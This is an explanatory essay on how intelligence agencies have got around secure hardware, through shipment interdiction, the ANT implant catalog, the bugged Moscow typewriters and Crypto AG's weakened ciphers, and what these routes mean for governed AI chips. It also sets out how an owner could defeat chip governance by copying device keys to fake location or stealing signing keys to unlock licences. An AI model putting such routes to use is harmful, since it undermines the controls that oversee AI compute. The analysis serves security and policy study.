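# How intelligence agencies get around secure hardware, and what this means for the keys of governed AI chips

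## What a secure chip protects, and what it has to trust

A secure chip is a processor that stores a secret key and resists attempts to read or alter its contents, even by an attacker who has it in a laboratory. Bank cards, SIM cards and smartphones contain such chips, and the accelerators that train and run AI models now have some of the same features. Secure chips protect data that intelligence agencies want. Leaked documents and press investigations describe several operations in which agencies obtained the data without opening a chip, by altering equipment on its way to the customer, secretly owning the company that sold it, or copying keys from company networks. Those operations are also relevant to a newer plan for AI chips that would report or limit their own use, because such chips would depend on much the same kinds of companies and keys.

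### Shared secrets and key pairs

The SIM card in a mobile phone is about as simple as a secure chip gets. It holds one secret number, called Ki. The Intercept (2015) described how a specialised company burns Ki onto the card and gives a copy to the phone operator. When the phone connects, the network sends a random number, the card computes an answer from that number and Ki, and the operator does the same calculation with its own copy. If the answers match, the operator accepts the card, and both sides derive a key for encrypting the traffic. Ki itself is never sent over the air, and the card has no command for reading it, so a thief who has the card would still have to extract Ki from the silicon.

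The weak point is the operator's copy of the key, because anyone who obtains it can compute every answer that the card can, without touching the card. *How Cryptosystems Are Really Broken*, a set of lecture slides by Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of RSA encryption, shows the same key at both ends of the line and then an "unfair attack", which is to steal the key. The Intercept reported, from leaked documents, that British and American agencies had taken such keys in bulk from the SIM maker Gemalto. The company denied a "massive theft", according to Android Central's *Gemalto denies 'massive theft' of SIM card encryption keys*.

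A public/private key pair removes the need for a second copy of the secret. The two keys are mathematically related, but it is infeasible to work out the private key from the public one. The holder of the private key uses it to sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. The checking side therefore stores no secret, but it must store the right public key, because an attacker who replaces that key with his own can sign any message and have it accepted. Key pairs also require more computation than shared secrets. According to Naked Security, a news site of the security firm Sophos, this was the main reason, as far as its writers knew, that older mobile networks kept using shared secrets.

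### Firmware, secure boot and the vendor's signing key

Firmware is the low-level code that starts a device and runs its basic functions. Vendors need to change it after sale to fix faults, but an attacker who could change it would control the device. Secure boot is the usual defense. The vendor signs each version of the firmware with a private signing key. At every start, the chip checks the signature against a public key and runs the code only if the check succeeds. That code may then check the next piece, and so on up to the operating system, forming a chain of trust.

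The chain begins at the root of trust, a small part of the device, usually fixed hardware and a stored key, that nothing earlier in the chain checks. The BlueField network processors of NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI accelerators, store a hash (a short fingerprint) of the public key, which the manufacturer programs permanently into tiny on-chip fuses, according to NVIDIA's *Secure Boot*. NVIDIA's H100 accelerator also has an on-chip root of trust and starts only with firmware that NVIDIA has signed, according to Nertney's *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (2023).

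Secure boot alone doesn't stop a chip from running an old firmware version with a known flaw, because that version's signature is still valid. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a remedy called rollback protection, in which the chip runs only firmware whose version number exceeds a value in its secure memory. A stolen signing key is harder to deal with, because the thief can give their own firmware any version number. Devices then have to stop accepting the key, which is called revocation, and the designers must provide for this in advance. According to NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* guide, Jetson Thor, a line of small computers for robots, allows for 16 keys, any of which can sign the start-up code. Fifteen of them can be revoked, and the last stays valid for the life of the device.

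All this depends on how securely the vendor keeps the private key. NVIDIA warned product makers in an older Jetson guide that "the security of your device depends on how securely you keep the key file." Careful organisations keep the key in a hardware security module instead of a file. This tamper-resistant machine generates keys and signs firmware internally, so staff can send in firmware and get back a signature without the key leaving the module. This makes the key hard to copy but does much less to prevent misuse. The module signs whatever arrives in an authorised request, so an intruder who controls the computer making the requests can get valid signatures without seeing the key.

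### Device keys and attestation

Secure boot checks the vendor's signature on the chip, whereas in attestation the chip itself signs a statement of what it is and what software it runs, and a remote party checks it. Each chip needs its own device key to do this. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, its Blackwell accelerators carry a private key that the manufacturer fuses in and that no software, firmware or host computer can see. When a customer wants to run a confidential workload, the chip produces a signed report with measurements of its state, and a verification service compares the report with known-good values. The customer releases secrets, such as the key that decrypts an AI model, only after this check.

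The verifier also needs evidence that a public key belongs to a genuine chip, so the vendor signs a statement to that effect, called a certificate. Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100* describes NVIDIA's certificate authority issuing one for each H100. There may be several levels of signer. For its network switch trays, NVIDIA lists a root authority, an intermediate authority whose key it stores at headquarters, and below them authorities at the manufacturing facilities, which certify individual devices. A verifier who accepts such a device relies on all of these keys. In principle, anyone able to use a factory's key could certify a device that NVIDIA never made.

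According to NVIDIA, a successful attestation proves that the accelerator is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware. This establishes their origin, but not that the firmware is free of flaws or that the vendor put nothing unwelcome in it. Nertney says that before attestation, the server's operating system has "implicitly trusted" the hardware vendors to have done the right thing. Attestation checks only some of what that trust covers, and the rest is still assumed.

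### From design to update

Following a chip through its life helps show what it has to trust. In **design**, the vendor's engineers write the logic, using circuit blocks and software tools from other firms. Their choices, including how the chip generates random numbers and whether a test port stays open, carry through to every later stage. A chip with a poor random-number generator produces guessable keys but can otherwise work perfectly, so ordinary testing may never reveal the flaw.

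**Fabrication** usually happens at another company. NVIDIA designs its accelerators, for example, but TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones. The chip's security therefore depends on the factory building the design it received and adding nothing. Inspection can only partly check this. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that the growing complexity of chips makes it harder for an attacker to find and target a security feature, but also harder for a defender to find a malicious circuit hidden in the chip.

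**Provisioning** means creating keys and loading them into devices, during or after manufacture. The chip depends on a handful of people and machines to use properly random keys, install the right public key and keep no copies. If the chip generates its device key internally, no copy has to exist anywhere else. If an outside machine generates the key and loads it in, that machine has held the key, and perhaps the keys for the rest of the batch. SIM card systems keep an outside copy by design.

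During **shipping**, carriers and warehouses handle the device. Nertney says customers can use the vendors' authenticity checks to detect meaningful modification in transit. But the checks cover only what they measure, and may miss a component added elsewhere in the server. Electronic tamper sensors need power, which a chip in a crate doesn't have, so O'Gara and colleagues suggest batteries or a continuous supply during transport. Petrie and Aarne add that, in designs where a separate guard processor monitors the accelerator, someone could divert some of the accelerators before the guard is installed.

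In **use**, the chip sits in a building that somebody else controls. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for resisting the most capable states, notes that the threat models of commercial AI accelerators exclude physical attacks. It adds that on Blackwell, memory isolation and code verification depend on a protected area in the server's main processor. The accelerator therefore also has to trust another vendor's chip and keys.

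**Updates** continue for as long as the chip is in service, and each one depends on the signing key. A valid signature shows only that someone able to use that key approved the code, not whether that person was an employee doing normal work, an intruder, or an employee under a secret order.

### Governed AI chips

A governed AI chip is an AI accelerator with a mechanism that reports or limits how, where or by whom the chip is used. O'Gara and colleagues give two examples of how this could work in practice.

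The first is location reporting. Servers at known places send the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply with its device key, and each server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of that server. Several servers together narrow the area. But if the owner can copy the device key into a second chip, that chip can answer from a permitted country while the original runs elsewhere.

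A periodic licence is a signed message that lets a chip run at full capacity for a certain amount of computation. The chip then slows or stops until the operator obtains another licence. Each licence names one chip and carries a serial number, so the operator cannot share it between chips or use it twice. Intel already sells licences that unlock functions on some of its processors. In a governed chip, a regulator or other licence provider would hold the private key, and the chip would store the public key in memory that nobody can alter. Petrie and Aarne think that a firmware update might add a similar check to existing accelerators. That check would hold only while the vendor kept control of its signing key, since anyone else with the key could sign firmware that omits the check.

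### Going around the chip

Attacking a chip means defeating its defences. An attacker may exploit an error in the chip's start-up code, disturb its power supply so that a signature check wrongly succeeds, or read and alter its circuits with laboratory instruments. O'Gara and colleagues describe some of these instruments as getting cheaper. Going around the chip means getting the same result at a point in its life where those defences do not apply.

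Shamir stated the idea in its best-known form in his Turing Award lecture, as the last of three "laws of security": "Cryptography is typically bypassed, not penetrated." Financial Cryptography's *Turing Lecture by Adi Shamir* (2004) reproduces the slide and a press report in which he says he knows of no major security failure caused by heavy-duty cryptanalysis, the mathematical breaking of ciphers. Threatpost's *'Fully Secure Systems Don't Exist'* reports that he repeated the law at a later RSA Conference.

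Shamir was talking about ciphers, but his remark is often applied more broadly. Someone who cuts open a chip and reads out its key has bypassed the cryptography by penetrating the chip. So even if the remark is always true, we can't infer from it how often states attack a chip's physical defences.

An attacker can get around those defences in four ways, which differ a good deal in how many devices they affect. The most valuable result is a class break, in which a single success defeats every device of a type.

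| Route | What the attacker does | What it yields | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interdiction | Diverts goods in transit, alters them and sends them on | An implant: secretly added hardware or firmware that gives an outsider access | The units that pass through the attacker's hands |
| Vendor subversion | Secretly controls or corrupts the company that designs, makes or sells the device, or gets it to adopt a weakened design | A flaw that the attacker knows about and the customer does not | Potentially every unit of the product |
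| Theft of device secrets | Copies keys where a company makes, stores or sends them | The power to decrypt a device's traffic or to impersonate it | The devices whose keys were in the haul |
| Theft or misuse of signing keys | Copies a signing key, or gets the vendor's own systems to sign | Firmware or licences that genuine chips accept | Every device that accepts the key, until revocation |

These routes overlap somewhat. Shamir's slides list the Swiss cipher-machine maker Crypto AG under "key stealing techniques", although it belongs under vendor subversion in the table. An agency may also combine routes, for instance by using a stolen key to sign the firmware it installs during an interdiction.

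### Who the attacker may be

The familiar attacker is an outsider who spies on the chip's owner. The owner and vendor then both want the protection to hold, and the outsider usually needs to keep the operation secret. The outsider may also be very well equipped. Thiergart and colleagues plan for operations in which roughly 1,000 skilled people work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

The owner of a governed chip may also be its attacker. O'Gara and colleagues stress how different this is from the traditional purpose of chip security, which was largely to protect users. An owner who wants to escape a limit has the hardware, the building and plenty of time, and doesn't need to intercept a shipment because the chips are delivered to him. Some owners would fear discovery, but others, such as a state that has decided to break an agreement, might not. A state that owns chips can also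 have its intelligence service try to get the vendor's or the regulator's signing key and use it to unlock them.

The last party to consider is the vendor's own government, which may be able to compel the company by law, persuade it quietly, or place people inside it. Customers would then receive a compromised product that is authentic and carries a valid signature. In the 1990s the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip for telephones, with a publicly acknowledged means for government agencies to listen once they had established their authority to do so. According to O'Gara and colleagues, concerns about privacy and technical weaknesses kept it from being widely adopted. A foreign buyer of governed AI chips would have similar worries about a hidden backdoor. Petrie and Aarne therefore require that their proposed system contain no backdoors for surveillance or control and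 no deliberate security flaws, and that third parties be able to verify its operation.

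## Interdiction: altering equipment on its way to the customer

In an interdiction, the vendor ships a genuine product in good faith. The attacker diverts it on its way to the customer, usually to add an implant, and then sends it on.

Counterfeiting also gives the customer a bad product, but that product is fake or relabelled, and the motive is usually money. A check on where a product came from can expose a counterfeit but may pass an interdicted router, because the vendor did make it. Remote hackers reach an installed device over a network and don't need to touch it. In vendor subversion, the flaw is already there when the product leaves the seller, as in the pagers that exploded in Lebanon in 2024, which Israeli intelligence reportedly supplied through front companies.

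### The NSA newsletter of June 2010

The fullest account of the practice comes from people who carried it out, in *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an article that a department chief at the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote for a top-secret internal newsletter. SIGINT is signals intelligence, the collection of other people's communications. The article became public in May 2014 with *No Place to Hide*, journalist Glenn Greenwald's book about the documents that former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked, according to Engadget's *Latest Snowden leak reveals the NSA intercepted and bugged Cisco routers* (2014).

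According to the article, staff intercept shipments of servers, routers and other network equipment on their way to the agency's targets and take them to a secret location. There, employees of Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the NSA unit that breaks into computers and networks, install "beacon implants". Once the device is running, the beacon contacts the agency's covert servers, so operators know the implant is in place and can start using it. The staff then repack the device and send it on to its original destination. One photograph shows people opening a parcel, and another shows a "load station" implanting a beacon.

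The German news magazine Der Spiegel had already described load stations in December 2013. Its *Inside TAO Documents Reveal Top NSA Hacking Unit* reported that agents there install malware on the electronics or add hardware, and can do everything afterwards from a remote computer. NSA officials told the magazine that TAO's work supports foreign intelligence collection, but declined to discuss specific allegations.

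In one example from the newsletter article, a beacon that the NSA had planted by interdiction called back after several months, and operators used it to break further into the device and survey the network around it. Der Spiegel published a more complete version of the article in January 2015, as the security writer Schneier noted in *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (2015). That version identifies the customer as the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment. The NSA had known that the equipment would go into Syria's internet backbone, but not that the country's mobile phone network ran over the same backbone.

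According to the NSA article, this access let TAO automatically copy call records showing who had phoned whom and where the subscribers were. From there, TAO reached the call records of other mobile networks in the region and a telephone switch that gave it the content of targets' calls. Interdiction alters few devices, but one altered device in the right place can expose the communications of millions of people who never bought it.

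The author counts such operations among the "most productive" in TAO because they place access points in advance inside networks that are hard to enter. This is a manager's view of the department's own work, in an article that invites colleagues to find out more. There is no figure for how many shipments the NSA diverted or how many beacons never called back, and no account of TAO's other work for comparison. But the author was writing for colleagues and did not expect the public to read it, and the Syrian result is specific. The article is good evidence that the NSA did this and that it worked at least once to great effect, but much weaker evidence about how often it worked.

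### Cisco's protest and the decoy addresses

The photographs caused more trouble than the text. As Techdirt pointed out in *Cisco Goes Straight To The President To Complain About The NSA*, the box in the picture has the name and logo of Cisco, the American maker of network equipment, on its side. The text doesn't identify any manufacturer, including the maker of the equipment that went to Syria.

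Cisco reviewed the allegations and reported in its *Customer Recommendations* that the allegations included no information about specific Cisco products or how the implants worked, and disclosed no new security vulnerability. That left the company with nothing to fix. Interdiction is awkward for an honest vendor, who can repair a flaw in the product but has little control over what someone does to it after it ships.

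John Chambers, then Cisco's chief executive, wrote to President Obama on 15 May 2014. Scuiletti (2014), in *Cisco CEO asks Obama to curb NSA surveillance*, quotes him as saying "We simply cannot operate this way", because customers trusted Cisco to deliver products of the highest integrity to their doorsteps. He wrote that the allegations, if true, would hurt global sales of American network technology, and he asked for standards of conduct to limit what the government could do. AFP, which obtained the letter, also quoted him as writing that "This issue affects an entire industry" (*Cisco chief writes to Obama to decry NSA activities*, 2014). A few days later Chambers told reporters that countries should agree not to "mess with the supply chain", according to Network Computing's *NSA Reports Prompt Chambers To Ask Obama For Changes* (2014).

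By March 2015 Cisco was offering to ship equipment to fake addresses, so that an agency watching for parcels bound for a particular customer would not recognise them. Readers of Schneier's report on the offer soon pointed out weaknesses. An agency with access to Cisco's customer records could match the decoy address to the real buyer. A tonne of network hardware arriving at an ordinary address would also look odd, and a decoy does not protect against equipment being altered at the factory. The measure probably makes interdiction harder, because the agency has to find the shipment first, but it depends on the vendor keeping its order records secret.

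### The ANT catalog

The newsletter article contains almost nothing about the implants themselves, but another leaked document describes them. In December 2013 Der Spiegel published about fifty pages of what looks like a mail-order catalog, from which NSA staff could order equipment and software made by a division called ANT. Appelbaum, Horchert and Stöcker, in *Shopping for Spy Gear* (2014 reprint), think the letters stand for Advanced or Access Network Technology. They do not say how the document reached them. The sheets in the catalog, the NSA's *ANT Product Data* (2008), are dated from June 2008 to April 2009, so they were about five years old when published.

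Each sheet describes one product, with a diagram, a status line and usually a price. The products include implants for hard drives, mobile phones, SIM cards, Dell and Hewlett-Packard servers, and firewalls and routers from Cisco, Juniper and Huawei. Others are bugs that fit inside a USB plug or a monitor cable, radar units that read signals from those bugs, and portable base stations that imitate a mobile network. Software implants often have a unit cost of $0, presumably because a further copy costs nothing to make. The doctored monitor cable costs $30, the USB plugs about $20,000 each (just over $1 million for fifty), and the most expensive base station $250,000.

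Most of the catalog has nothing to do with interdiction. The implant for Huawei routers, for instance, was to reach its target over the internet. Operators could install the one for Cisco firewalls remotely if another NSA implant was already on the device, and its sheet doesn't mention diverted shipments at all, so it would be a mistake to read it as a description of what was happening in the photograph. Six entries do name interdiction:

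| Entry | Equipment | Where the implant sits | Stated way in | Stated status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRONCHEF | A Hewlett-Packard server | Start-up firmware, plus added radio hardware | Interdiction | Ready for immediate delivery |
| GINSU | Desktop PCs | Hardware added to the computer's expansion bus | Interdiction | Released and deployed |
| DEITYBOUNCE | Dell servers | Start-up firmware | Remote access or interdiction | Released and deployed |
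| IRATEMONK | Desktops and laptops with common brands of hard drive | Hard-drive firmware | Remote access or interdiction | Released and deployed |
| SWAP | Computers running any of several operating systems | Start-up firmware and a reserved area of the hard drive | Remote access or interdiction | Released and deployed |
| WISTFULTOLL | Windows computers | Ordinary software that collects information about the machine | Remote access or interdiction | Released and deployed |

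Five of the six are installed below the operating system, the software such as Windows or Linux on which everything else runs. Virus scanners run inside the operating system and rely on it for information, so they can miss code that runs earlier or in a separate component. Appelbaum and colleagues add that such code can survive a complete wipe of the hard drive and then load new spyware onto a machine that its owner believes is clean. The catalog calls this "persistence".

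GINSU is the simplest example of this benefit. The NSA would have a software implant on the target computer to do the spying, and a piece of hardware that staff had added during the interdiction. Upgrading or reinstalling the operating system would remove the software but not the hardware, and GINSU could put the software back at the next restart. So erasing everything and starting again, the normal remedy for an infected computer, would fail, and the owner would see no sign of the failure.

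IRONCHEF went further by including a two-way radio in the added hardware. If the spying software vanished from the server, operators could reconnect by radio and reinstall it from a listening post. They could also learn whether it had disappeared in a routine reinstallation or because somebody had found it, which would help the agency decide whether to try again. The radio link would have kept working even if the owner had cut the server off from the internet or watched every packet on the network cable.

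Secure boot defends against some of this, since it should stop altered start-up firmware from running unless the attacker has found a flaw in the signature check or has the vendor's signing key. It helps less against added hardware like GINSU's, because the firmware on the board can be exactly what the vendor shipped. All six entries change the computer around the secure chip, or the code that the computer runs before anyone can inspect it, and none involves opening the chip and reading out its secrets.

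Keys could also matter for one of the catalog's SIM card implants, though it did not involve diverted parcels. According to the NSA sheet, the operator might need the card's keys to install the implant, depending on how the phone company had set up its security. An agency that had copied those keys from the card's maker would have found installation easier.

A catalog can establish that a supplier offered something, and roughly when, but not much about whether it was used. According to the status lines, an implant for Juniper firewalls was "deployed on many target platforms", one for the iPhone was still in development, and two for SIM cards had been released but not deployed. Even where a sheet lists an implant as deployed, it gives no target, date, number or result. Where a sheet offers remote access or interdiction, it doesn't show which one the NSA used, or whether it ever used interdiction.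 The prices don't include the work of finding the parcel, diverting it and getting it back on its way in time. The catalog is better read as a description of what the NSA could have done to a diverted computer in 2008 than as a record of six interdictions. The evidence that the NSA did divert computers comes from a newsletter, which indicates that it did.

Cisco told Der Spiegel that it does not work with any government to modify its equipment or put back doors in its products. Western Digital, Juniper and Huawei said they knew of no such modifications, while Dell said only that it complies with the laws of the countries where it operates. Appelbaum and colleagues found nothing in the documents to suggest that any of the companies had helped or known. This fits with interdiction, which appeals to agencies mainly because they don't have to tell the vendor.

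### The typewriters in Moscow

Both the newsletter and the catalog come from the attacker's side, and no customer has presented one of the altered machines they describe. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki 2012), a history published by the NSA's Center for Cryptologic History, is the best source on an operation in which the victim found the implants, took them apart and wrote up the results. It describes how Soviet intelligence bugged IBM electric typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow and the consulate in Leningrad.

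In 1983 an allied government warned the NSA that it had found an advanced Soviet bug in equipment at its own embassy. Crypto Museum identifies the country as France and the equipment as a teleprinter in Moscow. NSA analysts examined the bug and judged that there were probably more, because it had taken so much industrial effort to make. In February 1984 President Reagan approved a plan, code-named GUNMAN, to replace nearly every electronic machine that handled information in the US embassy in Moscow. The NSA would then search the old machines at its headquarters in Maryland.

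About ten tons of new equipment went into the embassy and eleven tons of old equipment came out. Most of the staff thought they were getting an upgrade. In Maryland, a team of about 25 people inspected and X-rayed each item, then compared the image with one of a machine they knew to be clean. They began with the cipher machines, where many of them expected to find bugs, but found none. On 23 July 1984 a technician noticed an extra coil on the power switch of a typewriter. He X-rayed the whole machine and saw a row of circuits inside a metal bar that ran along its length.

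The first batch of 44 typewriters contained six bugged machines. Inspectors who now knew what to look for found another seven in Moscow and three in Leningrad, for a total of sixteen. The earliest had reached Moscow in October 1976 and the latest in January 1984, so the operation had run for about eight years. The Soviets had used five versions of the implant, some with batteries and some that drew power from the typewriter.

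The implant detected keystrokes from the movement of the typewriter's parts. An IBM Selectric prints with a ball that turns and tilts to bring the right character over the ribbon, moved by a different combination of metal arms for each character. The Soviets had replaced six of the arms with ones that had strong magnets in their tips. Sensors in the hollow bar detected the magnets moving, and a circuit turned each keystroke into a four-bit code. After storing eight codes, the implant sent them in a very short radio burst to a listening post nearby. Four bits give only 16 values, so several characters presumably shared a code, and the NSA's analysts used the laws of probability to work out how the Soviets had likely recovered the text. The implant also missed spaces and hyphens, because the ball doesn't turn for them.

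This gave the Soviets the text of embassy documents before anyone had encrypted it, so even perfectly secure cipher machines would not have protected it. It is a very clear example of bypassing the protection, as Shamir's law describes.

The bugs went unnoticed for eight years, partly because the Soviets could turn them off by remote control when inspectors were in the building. The bugs also transmitted in bursts on frequencies close to those of Soviet television stations, where American instruments from the 1950s were unlikely to pick them out. Bad luck and bad analysis also played a part. In 1978 inspectors found an antenna in the embassy chimney, but the intelligence agencies never worked out what it was for. A technician examined typewriters the same year, but he assumed that any bug would draw on the mains, when those in use at the time ran on batteries, so he X-rayed only the motor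 and power parts.

GUNMAN counts as interdiction if the Soviets installed the implants before the typewriters were delivered. The implants are beyond doubt, and the evidence for installation before delivery is good but indirect. Maneki, following an FBI report, writes that the Soviets "most likely" did the work while their customs officials had the typewriters. NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician needed only half an hour, and there was no sign that an American had helped. But the FBI couldn't trace when each machine had arrived or which office had used it, because the State Department destroyed such records every two years. The damage was also hard to measure because the operation had gone on for so long.

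To protect the replacement shipment, NSA staff coated components with material that would show tampering and sealed machines in plastic bags that they thought the Soviet Union couldn't copy. They put microscopic marks on the staples that held the wrapping, fitted the trailers with light sensors to record when anyone opened the doors, and sent couriers along. As far as the agency knew, nobody interfered with the shipment. Such precautions also depend on the customer. In the spring of the same year, a colleague visiting a US Navy ship found that the man in charge of its cipher keys was storing fish bait in the NSA's tamper-evident bags.

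### The Supermicro story

The hardest case to judge is one that no document or altered machine supports. In October 2018, Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley reported in Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Big Hack* that a unit of the Chinese military had got tiny chips added to server circuit boards made for Supermicro, a Californian company. Their sources said the altered servers had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. They reported that the chips were added at subcontractors' factories in China, before shipping, so even by their account this was closer to vendor subversion than to interdiction. The case is still relevant here for what it shows about evidence, because the alleged result, an unwanted component on a genuine board, is the same.

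Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied the story in unusually specific terms. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre each said they had no reason to doubt the companies. In December 2018 Supermicro announced that an outside investigations firm had tested a sample of its boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg has never withdrawn the story. In 2021 it published a second long article with further sources, which Supermicro also rejected. As far as is publicly known, nobody outside the alleged investigation has examined an altered board.

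There are reasons both to believe the story and to doubt it. Robertson and Riley cited 17 people, some of them officials, and many anonymous sources have been right about intelligence matters. The companies had commercial reasons to deny the story, and an agency that had found such a chip might well want to keep it secret. The US government kept its discovery of the bugged typewriters secret for eight months, until CBS News learned of it, and the NSA did not publish its history of the case until 28 years after the discovery. A few years of official silence would therefore be only weak evidence against the story.

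But the companies flatly denied particular events instead of staying silent, at some legal risk if those denials were false. Thousands of servers held by some 30 companies should also have left at least one board for an independent laboratory to examine. The GUNMAN implants, by contrast, are on display in a museum, and they already show that a state can hide a bug in equipment. The Supermicro story adds nothing reliable about how often states do so. The allegation is best treated as unproven and left out of any count of known cases.

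### Custody, scale and traces

To interdict a shipment, an attacker has to know which parcel is going to which customer, hold it long enough to alter the equipment, and return it without a suspicious delay. The Soviet Union could do this easily for goods entering Moscow because its own customs service handled them. According to the NSA article, the agency relied on the support of Intelligence Community partners. States have an advantage over criminals here, and states that the goods pass through have an advantage over other states. US authorities have reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments of AI chips to catch smugglers, which requires the same kind of access.

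Interdiction also has to be done shipment by shipment. The Soviets took years to put sixteen altered typewriters in place, each modified by hand, and the operation gave them no access to machines they had not handled. The method suits an agency targeting one telephone company or embassy much better than one targeting every router of a given model, and it would be a laborious way to disable the governance functions of AI chips that a vendor ships by the hundred thousand. The owner of a governed chip already has it in hand, so interdiction is more likely to be used by an outsider who wants access to a particular data centre. For that purpose, altering another component in the server might work as well as altering the accelerator.

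An implant also leaves evidence in the victim's building for as long as the operation lasts, whether it is an object or altered code, while copying a key leaves the original in place. A customer who knows what a clean machine looks like can find the implant, and inspecting even a sample of a shipment puts the whole operation at risk. Maneki describes how, in 1984, the NSA learned from the first typewriter how the implant sensed keystrokes, how it sent its signals and where the Soviets had hidden it. Within about three months, the agency's reports covered machines in Leningrad as well as Moscow.

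## Secret control of the vendor and weakened designs

In vendor subversion, the product already has the flaw when it leaves the vendor, and nobody alters it on the way to the customer. An inspector can expose an interdicted router by comparing it with a clean one of the same model, but if every unit has the flaw, there is no clean one to compare it with.

An intelligence agency can have different degrees of control over a vendor. In informal cooperation, the company stays in private hands, but an owner or manager does what the agency asks in return for money, export licences or other help. Under secret ownership, the agency buys the company and chooses its managers, while most of the staff believe they work for an ordinary business. The agency can instead set up a front company, often to reach one particular customer. It can also persuade a standards body to approve a design with a hidden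 weakness, which honest companies then build into their products.

### Hagelin and Friedman

The Swiss cipher-machine maker Crypto AG at first cooperated informally with intelligence agencies and later came under their secret ownership. The Washington Post and the public broadcasters ZDF of Germany and SRF of Switzerland revealed the operation in February 2020, as DW reported in *US, Germany spied on countries via Swiss firm* (2020). They had obtained internal histories from the CIA and the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, by Paul Reuvers and Marc Simons, gives a very detailed account of those histories. Reuvers and Simons had advised the journalists on technical matters.

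Boris Hagelin, a Swedish engineer, made his fortune in the Second World War by selling the US Army the rights to a portable cipher machine. An American factory built about 140,000 of the machines. Hagelin's friend William Friedman was an American army cryptographer who later became the NSA's chief cryptologist. After the war, most countries encrypted their messages on Hagelin's equipment, and American codebreakers could read them. But Hagelin was developing a better machine, the CX-52, and none of the codebreakers' existing methods worked on it.

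In 1950 Friedman proposed that Hagelin sell only "readable" machines, whose encryption the Americans could break, and let the CIA control sales of the secure ones. Hagelin would get $700,000. American officials turned the plan down because they didn't trust him, and rejected a revised version the next year. Hagelin behaved as though they had accepted. He gave the Americans details of his customers, and in 1952 sent Friedman a nearly finished CX-52 to examine. The Americans also had leverage over him, because they could ruin his sales by releasing surplus wartime machines onto the market. Nobody put the understanding in writing, but the two sides discussed it again in 1953, 1955 and 1957.

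In November 1960 the CIA and Hagelin signed a contract. He received $600,000 for lost sales and $75,000 a year as a consultant, and agreed not to sell secure machines to certain countries. In 1963 the CIA and the NSA arranged to rewrite the instruction manuals so that customers would get different guidance on secure use, which could make the same machine strong in one country and weak in another. From 1965 the NSA also designed cipher logic for the company's new models. This allowed the CIA to supply weak machines to certain customers, whereas before it had mostly kept them from getting secure ones.

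### The purchase of June 1970

By the late 1960s Hagelin was in his seventies, and the French and German services had offered to buy him out. The Americans wanted the Germans as partners but not the French. In June 1970 the CIA and the BND bought Crypto AG for 25 million Swiss francs, about $7 million, and each paid half. They called the operation Thesaurus and later Rubicon.

They hid the purchase by using intermediaries. A German trust company bought the firm's Liechtenstein holding company for a federal property office, which was acting for the BND. The shares were bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the paper certificates, so the BND could give half of them to the CIA without telling the trust company or the Liechtenstein lawyers. The German electronics company Siemens had backed out of becoming a co-owner, but it agreed to pose as the owner if anyone asked.

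The new owners also had to get weak ciphers past the company's own engineers, very few of whom knew the secret. NSA experts came to the factory as employees of a cover company called Intercom Associates and advised on algorithms. The BND's cipher bureau influenced the company through an advisory board that Siemens provided. Around 1980 the partners also recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor, as the company's scientific adviser. He reworked his colleagues' strong designs into ones the agencies could break, and Reuvers and Simons write that explaining the changes to those colleagues was the hardest part of his job.

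### Ciphers that looked sound

An electronic cipher machine of this period used a short key to generate a long stream of ones and zeros, which it added to the message. The receiving machine used the same key to generate the same stream, then subtracted it. The message was safe as long as an eavesdropper could not predict the stream.

The machines generated the stream with shift registers. A shift register is a row of bits that moves by one place at each step. The bit at the end drops out as output, and the machine fills the gap at the other end by adding bits from selected positions. The choice of positions and the way several registers work together largely determine how hard it is to recover the key from the output. Peter Jenks of the NSA found a way to design a register whose output looked random to outsiders but which the agency could exploit. A customer who ran ordinary statistical tests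 on the output might have found nothing wrong.

Jenks first tried the idea on the mechanical CX-52. If a customer set up the original machine badly, its pattern repeated after a short time, which made it easy to break. Jenks lengthened the cycle but made the wheels move in a way he could predict. Crypto AG advertised the result as a more secure model, and customers ordered it in large numbers.

One journalist later claimed that the company's machines secretly transmitted their keys along with the message. According to Crypto Museum, this was true of only one product, a voice encryptor called the CSE-280. In the rest, the back door was a weaker cipher. The agencies still had to intercept each message and use computers to break it, but the amount of computing needed was practical for them.

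The company could also supply a secure version of the same logic. Switzerland was one of the few countries to receive it, according to Swissinfo's *Investigation opened into Swiss encryption firm linked to CIA*. The partners first agreed that every NATO member would get it too, but the NSA kept taking allies off the list, including Italy, Spain, Greece, Türkiye and eventually Belgium. The BND objected to spying on its allies this way.

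### The customers and what the agencies read

More than 100 countries bought Crypto AG's machines, Swissinfo reports. At its height, the company was the preferred supplier to 80 to 90 per cent of the world market. Iran, Iraq, Egypt, Libya, Pakistan, Argentina and the Vatican were among the targets.

According to the leaked histories, the NSA could read about 57 per cent of the enciphered messages it intercepted in 1977, and without the company the share would have been 29 per cent at most. By 1980 it could read 96 per cent of the traffic it intercepted from the electronic machines whose design the partners had influenced. In 1988 it decrypted 19,000 Iranian messages, which was most of Iran's traffic. These figures come from the agencies themselves, which were proud of the operation, and outsiders cannot check them. Even if the figures are generous, the operation worked on a much larger scale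 than interdiction. The Soviets needed years to place sixteen altered typewriters, while every government that bought a model with a weak cipher was exposed. Customers paid for the machines, and the BND spent some of the company's profits on other operations.

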